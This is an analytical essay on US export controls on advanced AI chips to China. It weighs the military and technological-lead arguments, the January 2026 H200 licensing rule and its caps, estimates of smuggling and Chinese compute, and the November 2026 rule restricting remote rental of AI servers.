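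Chips are easier to hide than equipment that the seller's staff install, because they can change hands several times. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military buyers, though not all of those deals involved Nvidia products. One supplier, Sitonholy, was an "elite" Nvidia partner when it won a contract with a Cyberspace Force unit in 2022, and the Commerce Department did not sanction it until 2024. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes restricted chips hidden inside large university orders that covered many products and vendors. The second premise is therefore fairly well supported for resold chips.

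### Signs of delay

The controls have made it harder for the PLA to buy chips. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages after the controls began. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research body of the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to re-advertise them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA needed about a year to adapt, which it did by accepting lower specifications and buying through new suppliers, including shell companies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security called its controls effective but conceded that they had "not entirely prevented" diversion.

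All this evidence is about purchasing. None of these studies measures whether the controls delayed a missile, a hacking tool or a surveillance system. A year's wait for servers might delay a project by a year, or not at all if the engineers carried on with the chips they had.

### How many chips an army needs

Nvidia says the quantities are trivial. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a spokesperson said it was "silly" to think the PLA would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Another spokesperson told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more.

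The procurement records partly support the company. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in about six months of university and research contracts, enough to fill seven common servers. Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities that wanted H200s, but no sign that they wanted many. But in the largest contract in WireScreen's records, NUDT awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers, well beyond a few dozen chips.

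An army can also do a lot with one server. In *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, Thubron reports analysts' warnings that laboratory-scale computing can help adapt open-weight models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. This answers Nvidia's argument but also exposes a weakness in the controls. If eight chips are enough, a ban has to keep out almost every chip, and the current one falls far short. The Wire China cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The controls have a better chance of slowing the training of a new frontier model, which requires thousands of chips at once.

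Nvidia also says that China has more than enough domestic chips for its army. Reuters reviewed patents, most of them from institutions that do military research, and found 35 that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Many PLA tenders require domestic technology, but PLA units keep asking for Nvidia's products. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports a US congressional commission's view that Chinese processors still lag behind American ones. The Chinese government could still give its army first pick of Huawei's chips, which would leave Chinese companies with the shortage.

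### Old chips and civilian users

Critics also point out that many military systems run on old chips. A missile's computer has to survive heat and vibration, but it doesn't need the computing power used to train a language model. Officials can answer that they are mainly concerned with the machines used to design weapons and plan operations. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that advanced chips are "necessary" for this work. NUDT went on the Entity List over suspected nuclear simulations five years before Nvidia released the A100. Slower machines can evidently do useful weapons work, although faster chips let engineers run more simulations or more detailed ones.

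The objection about civilians is harder to answer. Until January 2026, a Chinese hospital or car maker that wanted an H100 faced the same presumption of denial as a missile laboratory, and one that wants a more powerful chip still does. Even military institutions want chips for work that looks civilian. The H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought in October were for its management school, and Reuters found that the PLA Air Force Medical University wanted eight for research on medical AI and biosurveillance.

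A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it intended the controls "to be as focused as possible", and it narrowed some of them. Its November 2026 rule on rented compute makes an exception for recommender systems, a common commercial use.

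### From a blacklist to a whole country

Northwestern Polytechnical University does research on missiles and military aircraft. A government can justify refusing it chips by showing only that the university does this work and that the chips would help. Few civilians lose anything, and the government need not make any claim about the rest of the Chinese economy.

Justifying a countrywide ban also requires showing that chips in civilian hands would strengthen the PLA enough to outweigh what civilians lose. One argument is that chips sold to civilians are diverted to the military. Diversion has also happened under the countrywide ban, so what matters is how many more chips would reach the PLA if civilian sales were legal, and nobody has a good estimate of that. In January 2026 the US moved towards the narrower approach when it decided to consider H200 sales to China case by case while keeping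 the Entity List restrictions. This has been a poor test of that approach so far, because in mid-2026 the Chinese authorities were stopping the country's AI companies from buying H200s.

The PLA can also benefit from chips without anyone breaking the rules. If DeepSeek bought chips legally, kept to every licence condition and published a model, the PLA could download it, and no check on the buyer could prevent this. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial laboratories will slow the PLA too, because those laboratories develop China's best models and the PLA is adopting them.

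This is the better argument for a countrywide ban, and the tenders that specify DeepSeek make it more than speculation. But it works only if a new Chinese model would give the PLA something that an older one, or an open-weight model from another country, would not. The argument's limits are also unclear, because good universities and cheap electricity help an army in the long run too. A government that tried to deny China everything of that kind would be trying to keep the country behind in general, which is a different aim and needs its own justification.

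## The argument from keeping a technological lead

Three weeks before the first AI chip controls, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, which many other technologies depend on. Previously, he said, it had worked on a "sliding scale" and needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

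Under the old approach, when China's best chip improved, American officials could allow sales of a newer one and still be two generations ahead. Under Sullivan's formula, a chip never becomes old enough to sell as long as it would help the buyer catch up. The formula also leaves out how a chip would lead to harm, which supporters of the military argument at least tried to explain. Sullivan called leadership in computing a national security imperative in its own right.

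In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and most policies seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. This is a problem for the fifth question above, about what result would show that a control works, because no result can show that officials have done enough if the goal is the largest possible lead.

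A lead can have a definite purpose, though. Suppose an American model can find and exploit software flaws, and a Chinese model will be able to do the same six months later. American companies then have six months to repair their systems. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that a lead would also let democracies slow AI development for safety without falling behind. In either case, officials could work out how long the lead needs to be by estimating how long the repairs or the slowdown would take.

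### Withholding chips and selling them

American politicians have drawn two opposite policies from the same goal. The argument for withholding chips goes like this:

1. Developers need enormous amounts of compute to train frontier models, run experiments and serve customers.
2. China cannot make enough good chips to replace the ones it would buy from American companies.
3. Each chip that the United States withholds therefore leaves Chinese developers with less compute, and the American lead grows.

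David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, bases this argument on the gap in chip quality and output. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said more bluntly in January 2026 that if Nvidia sold freely to China, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

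The argument for selling has different premises:

1. Chinese developers will buy chips from somebody, and Huawei gets the orders that American companies may not fill.
2. Orders give a chip designer money for its next design, and they give it programmers who write software for its chips.
3. Selling China somewhat older American chips therefore holds Huawei back and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while American developers use the newest chips.

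President Trump made a version of this argument when he announced the H200 sales in December 2025. He said the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also said the chips on offer were generations behind. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, as saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

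The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, applied the argument for selling chips mainly to friendly countries. It promoted exports of a complete American package of chips, models and software to allies, and it called for stricter enforcement of the controls on adversaries. Extending the argument to China also requires assuming that a government that wants to stop using American chips will let its companies become dependent on them. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, defended chip sales to China because they would deny Huawei a market. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", and such a short lead seems a better reason to withhold chips than to sell them.

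The two sides mostly disagree about whether Huawei could quickly make enough chips for the whole Chinese market. If it could, an export ban would mainly cost Nvidia money, but if it could not, American chips would add to China's supply without replacing many Chinese ones.

### A compromise in writing

The January 2026 rule on the H200 gives each side something by letting American companies sell chips to China while limiting the chips' performance and quantity. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. It has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, but it has more memory and a higher bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials seem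 to have set the limits to fit these two products.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much the change narrows the hardware gap. Before the change, the best controlled chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best chip China could buy freely. With H200-class chips on sale, the ratio falls to 3.54.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions should ensure that the buying country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" American capabilities or supply. This goal is much weaker than Sullivan's, since it would still be met if China reached nine-tenths of American capacity.

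Officials calculate the quantity cap separately for each product, as half of the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers since its launch. An older chip that Americans bought in large numbers therefore has a high cap even if few of them still want it, and their purchases of newer chips don't raise that cap.

The condition that sales to China must not reduce American supply is hard to meet with the H200. TSMC makes its processor on the same process and packaging lines as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). TSMC's chief executive had said the company's most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2026.

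The testing requirement has a clearer use, which is to stop exporters from passing off a better chip as an H200. The chips come from Taiwan, so the requirement also brings them into the United States, where the government can collect a 25% tariff before they leave.

Other conditions address the military argument. The exporter must confirm that no military user will receive the chips or rent time on them. If the buyer is a cloud company, neither it nor its cloud customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a customer from publishing an open-weight model. The PLA can get DeepSeek's models without buying them because their weights are published. American officials would probably struggle to enforce this condition in Beijing.

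Checks on the buyers have already had problems. New Matrix, one of the approved companies, listed an empty building as its address and had owners with ties to a restricted private equity firm, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts told the newspaper they thought the company was a front.

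### How much compute the cap allows

CNAS estimated the cap from sales to the end of 2025:

1. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of another 97,000.
2. About 85% of this went to customers in the United States, or roughly 1.78 million H200-equivalents.
3. Half of that is about 890,000.

The 85% is the weakest number because CNAS had no country breakdown of H200 sales and instead used the American share of AI supercomputers outside China. That share comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since many systems are available over the cloud. The total would rise to about 2.3 million if officials allowed every chip below the limits, including the H100.

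CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Licensed imports up to the cap would more than triple that year's supply of new chips, not counting smuggled ones. The 390,000 figure is the midpoint of two outside forecasts, equivalent to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s, so the cap is between 1.6 and 3.9 times forecast domestic output. IFP (2026), the Institute for Progress in Washington, estimated imports of up to one million chips, about four times domestic output.

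The effect on China's total stock is smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the compute available to China, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on chip counts and about 2.8 million based on what Chinese AI services need. (An H200 counts as one H100 because TPP ignores memory.) Adding 890,000 would increase that stock by about a third. By October 2026 IFP put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on its study. The cap would add about a fifth to that figure. Both totals include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

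A fixed number of chips also matters less each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. CNAS accepts that the American lead would keep widening if exports stayed at the cap. It worries mainly about the precedent, since Nvidia could next ask for the same treatment for Blackwell chips.

Actual exports have fallen far short of the cap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the approved orders were still marked "not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's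 *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk, although several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping. Because the policy of selling has hardly been tried, almost all the evidence below comes from years when exports were denied.

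### Who has the compute

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022, and China has received about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of each year's new supply was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*.

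Estimates of China's share of AI computing power depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave China 15% of the performance of known large systems in early 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only the systems that researchers could verify.

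The United States is far ahead on any of these counts, but that alone does not show that the controls caused the lead, because American companies also spend much more. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in AI infrastructure and related areas in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major players (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). Spending on that scale would produce a large lead even without controls.

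Prices are better evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. By the end of October 2026, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The shortage is real, though Beijing's own import limits explain some of the recent price rise.

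Smuggling has made up for part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, so the low end is fairly well supported, but the rest is a model's estimate of undetected smuggling.

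Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because customs offices classify goods differently. According to Quartz, Huang used to say that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" because the servers weigh nearly two tons, but Kessler contradicted him.

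These estimates count against the controls, because a third of a country's compute is a large share to get past them. They also weaken the claim that Chinese chips are an easy substitute, since buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers' prices and risk a broken supply chain if Huawei could meet their needs. The cap of 890,000 is larger than the median estimate of all smuggled deliveries by the end of 2025, so legal sales at that level would do more than formalize an existing trade.

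### Chinese chips

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's production in 2026 will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for all American production.

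Huawei can partly compensate for its weaker chips by linking many of them together. According to TechCentral, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, cited this method when he told the *People's Daily* that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions. But the method requires more chips, and Huawei is short of them. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

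Epoch identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output. This weakens the argument for selling chips to China if Huawei can sell every chip it builds, because an H200 that Nvidia sells to Alibaba then gives Alibaba more compute without taking an order away from Huawei. In that case, American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold Huawei back more than competition from Nvidia could.

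### How far behind Chinese models are

China's best models score about as well on a wide range of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that either side keeps private.

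Stanford's figure makes the gap look much smaller. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the leading American model was 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one on Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the better one. The percentage means little because Arena scores have no natural zero. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, a 39-point difference, which on Arena's scale means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, which may not reflect how models perform on the hardest tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, was well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

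The United States has about 16 times China's compute but leads by only six and a half months. IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. China's government has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

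IFP's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much H200 exports at the cap would shorten the American lead. A compute ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each would add a little over three months. Increasing Chinese compute by a third is about four-tenths of a doubling, which would shorten the lead by about six weeks, not counting distillation. The effect could be larger if Chinese companies used all the new chips for training. Even so, the estimate gives little support to Mast's prediction that China would overtake the United States, at least with exports at the level of the cap.

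Chinese AI companies themselves call the shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress, according to CNAS. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes him saying a year earlier that he wanted "as much computational power as possible", but that shows only ambition, and most American developers would say the same. Developers can also have other reasons to complain about a shortage, such as excusing a late model or persuading Beijing to admit more Nvidia chips.

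Developers' use of Chinese chips is probably more informative. DeepSeek's next model was late because the company used Huawei chips to train it, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the exclusively Chinese models it counted had been trained on Chinese chips.

### Whether the controls build up Chinese chipmakers

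The usual objection to withholding chips is that it speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency, and there is some evidence for this. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum. Huawei has also brought forward a new training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Chinese programmers have learned to get more out of the chips they have, for example by processing many users' requests together.

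Revenue is an awkward measure because a company in a closed market can charge more for the same chip. Huawei also started from a low base, and Nvidia grew so fast in the same years that Huawei is still small beside it. China's policy of self-sufficiency also began before the controls. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, China adopted a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, as King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* points out. IFP reports that when the United States did offer chips, Chinese regulators barred companies from buying two of the weaker Nvidia models, apparently to protect the market for domestic chips.

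The objection combines two claims. One is that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which is surely true. The other is that they help Huawei make more and better chips. The chip ban does send Huawei customers and money, but the controls on equipment and memory limit what it can build with that money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips. More customers should help to fix that in time. For now the limits on production seem to matter more, but nobody can observe how large Huawei would be without any controls.

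Chinese developers also still depend on American technology despite the ban. IFP expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, through legal imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services. Selling more chips to China is therefore not the only way to keep its developers using American technology.

China's supply of high-bandwidth memory could affect how far Huawei can replace Nvidia. Futurum expects Chinese companies to master the next generation of this memory by 2028, while Epoch thinks that domestic production will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If Futurum is right, Huawei could fill many of the orders that Nvidia loses, and a ban would slow Chinese developers much less. The first premise of the argument for selling would then hold, but the argument also depends on Beijing letting the chips in.

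## When renting compute counts as a security risk

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may still be able to rent them. Its engineers can log in to a data center in Malaysia, upload their code and training data, train a model on a few thousand Nvidia chips, and download the weights some weeks later. The chips never leave the data center, but the company gets the same model it would have trained on its own chips and can pass the weights to the PLA just as easily.

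The security interest therefore lies in who uses a chip's output, wherever the chip is. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that it is no longer enough for an exporter to show that the servers are in a friendly country. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the harms that officials fear: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disrupted military balances.

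Officials cite much the same harms when they restrict compute rental as when they refuse to sell chips, and they describe the rental rule as a logical extension of the older controls. Because rental is just another path to those harms, the argument for restricting it can't be stronger than the argument for denying the chips. It is weaker if a compute provider can stop a dangerous customer when a chip seller could not.

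### How American law came to cover rented chips

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that the provider sends its customer no commodity, software or technology.

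In October 2023 the bureau released the ownership test for chip buyers, which took effect on 17 November. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was. It was unclear whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company bought and rented to a Chinese one. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that the bureau asked for public comments on how to deal with cloud rental.

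When the bureau gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued three guidance documents to partly replace it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes them as help for exporters in spotting diversion. One warned that a supplier might need a licence to provide chips to a cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would train models for Chinese customers and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training seemed to remain legal. According to the National Law Review, the guidance also advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

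Exporters then asked whether the 2023 requirement had disappeared along with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved it to another section of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied and that companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies needed licences wherever they were located. The guidance did not mention rental, and it allowed genuine data center operators to keep using the chips they had.

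The Chinese model Kimi K3 seems to have sped up the next step, a US rule on remote access to AI servers. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the model's developer, Moonshot, had trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026) cites a report that the model was one of the driving forces behind the planned rule. The bureau released the Remote Access Rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split.

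### What a chip supplier has to find out

The centre of the rule is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Suppose a company wants to ship Nvidia servers to a data center in Germany:

1. It asks whether the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. A company whose ultimate parent is based there counts too.
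2. It includes the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot escape by spreading one large cluster over four buildings.
3. It looks past the direct customer. If a Swiss company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies a model to one, that use counts.
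4. It obtains the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
5. If the answers put the data center over the threshold, it applies for a licence. No licence exceptions are available, and the bureau reviews applications case by case.

If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must therefore know who its customer's customers are, and sometimes who their customers are. On a broad reading, the third step could cover a European developer that rents chips near Frankfurt and sells its finished model to a Chinese airline.

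The duties continue after delivery. If the German operator later takes on a large Chinese tenant, it needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved and the operator may have had no part in importing them. The regulations treat a change of use inside a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". WilmerHale notes that this also applies to American companies' foreign data centers.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The deadline applies to anyone supplying a "significant" volume, a term the bureau does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that operators can reasonably expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

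### How much computing power the threshold allows

The National Law Review worked out how many units of common hardware would exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
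| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 chips are few by the standards of frontier training. Nvidia's spokesperson told The New York Times that an advanced AI system runs on 100,000 chips or more, and 758 would be less than 1% of that. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice what the 758 chips provide.

But training a good model does not always require a frontier cluster. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its main model of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s could have done the same work in roughly five months. That makes the low threshold easier to defend, at least in cases where a developer is willing to wait that long.

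The threshold is less effective at addressing concerns about military use. An army can adapt an existing open-weight model on a single server, and a tenant renting 100 chips is far below the threshold. Other controls on military users still apply, but enforcing them requires someone to recognise that the user is military. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and apparently keep each operator under the threshold. It would be hard to train one large model that way, but the company could run many experiments.

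### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. This requirement is mainly meant to prevent smuggling, as officials consider diversion unusually likely in these five countries. When officials review an application, they consider the quality of the country's export controls and how well it cooperates with the bureau.

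Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence, provided that the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, product, total processing performance (TPP) and quantity for each shipment. They are still subject to the rental threshold. Microsoft can therefore bring chips to a data center in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. Officials may find American companies easier to hold to account, but the exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

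The Commerce Department can add countries to the five. Greenberg Traurig reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. By contrast, a July 2026 decision lets the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence.

### Cases that test the definition

A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia gets the same output as one that rents them in Johor. But the National Law Review points out that the rule's terms do not cover the data center in Virginia, because nobody has exported the chips. If the security interest were only in who uses the output, this would leave a very large gap in the rule.

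There is a legal and a practical explanation for treating chips differently depending on where they are. The legal one is that the bureau regulates exports, and a chip that stays in the United States is hard to treat as an export. The practical one is that American officials can serve a court order on an operator in Virginia far more easily than on one in Johor. The second explanation is reasonable, but it makes the security interest about uses that the government cannot supervise, which implies that a well-supervised data center in Germany shouldn't worry officials much either.

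The law treats a foreign subsidiary according to where its parent is headquartered, on the presumption that whatever a Chinese company's Singaporean unit learns or builds will reach headquarters in China. This is often true of a software company but less obviously true of a Chinese carmaker's crash-test laboratory in Europe. The required checks on ownership and control are meant to catch the opposite case, in which a Chinese start-up moves its headquarters abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the bureau appears to be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

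The treatment of subsidiaries has also been inconsistent. When the bureau opened H200 sales to China in January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for the foreign units of Chinese companies, according to the Federal Register. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence for a chip in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for the same chip at its Singapore subsidiary. A&O Shearman describes the policy since November as case-by-case for both China and the foreign units.

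Officials mainly want to stop companies from training advanced models, but the threshold counts computing power used for any purpose, including inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Covering inference makes some sense, because a company that serves its customers from rented chips can keep its own scarce chips for training, and much of modern training itself consists of running a model many times and scoring the answers. But a Chinese airline that runs a customer-service chatbot on 800 rented H100s needs the same licence as DeepSeek would, even though the airline poses no obvious threat.

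The bureau made one exception based on what the compute is used for. An exporter needs no licence if the data center provides compute only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users, and if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could use a Malaysian data center under this exception to choose which videos to show people, but not to generate videos, because the definition excludes anything that creates new content.

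The exclusion is a sensible attempt to spare harmless work, but it depends on someone monitoring that work, because a tenant can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

### Whether rental was already illegal

In November the bureau also declared that the 2023 rule had always covered much of the rental business. According to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, the older control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips sent to Chinese companies as recipients or end users. On this reading, a chip is also "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it through somebody else or rents more than half of the data center's computing power. The bureau advised companies in violation to come forward.

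A lot of money could depend on whether the bureau is right. If it is, a supplier that sold servers to a data center in Johor in 2024, knowing that the main tenant would be a Chinese company, broke the law at the time.

The bureau's best argument is that "for" is broader than "to". Its old advice also concerned providing computing capacity as a service, whereas the 2023 control covers shipments of hardware. It is therefore consistent to hold that a cloud provider exports nothing when a customer logs in, and that a supplier needs a licence to ship a server meant for that customer.

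The bureau's own conduct suggests that it had not already restricted most cloud rental. In October 2023 it asked the public how to address rental, which would have been odd if it had just restricted most of it. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a reply to that request, treated the new control as solving the problem of Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad, and discussed Chinese customers of American clouds as a matter still to be decided. The bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but has not become law. In May 2026 the bureau had an obvious chance to mention rental and did not.

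Most lawyers who have written about the rule are unpersuaded by the bureau's claim. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a gap in the earlier law. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. The National Law Review calls the bureau's claim "regulatory prestidigitation".

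However, Nvidia was already requiring its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services before the rule appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That is just under the bureau's 50% line. Nvidia may have had other reasons, but the figure suggests that at least one company took the majority-use reading seriously. Overall, the bureau's reading of its own wording is tenable, but its claim that everybody should have known that reading is weak. This weakness would matter a great deal if the bureau tried to punish someone for a shipment in 2024.

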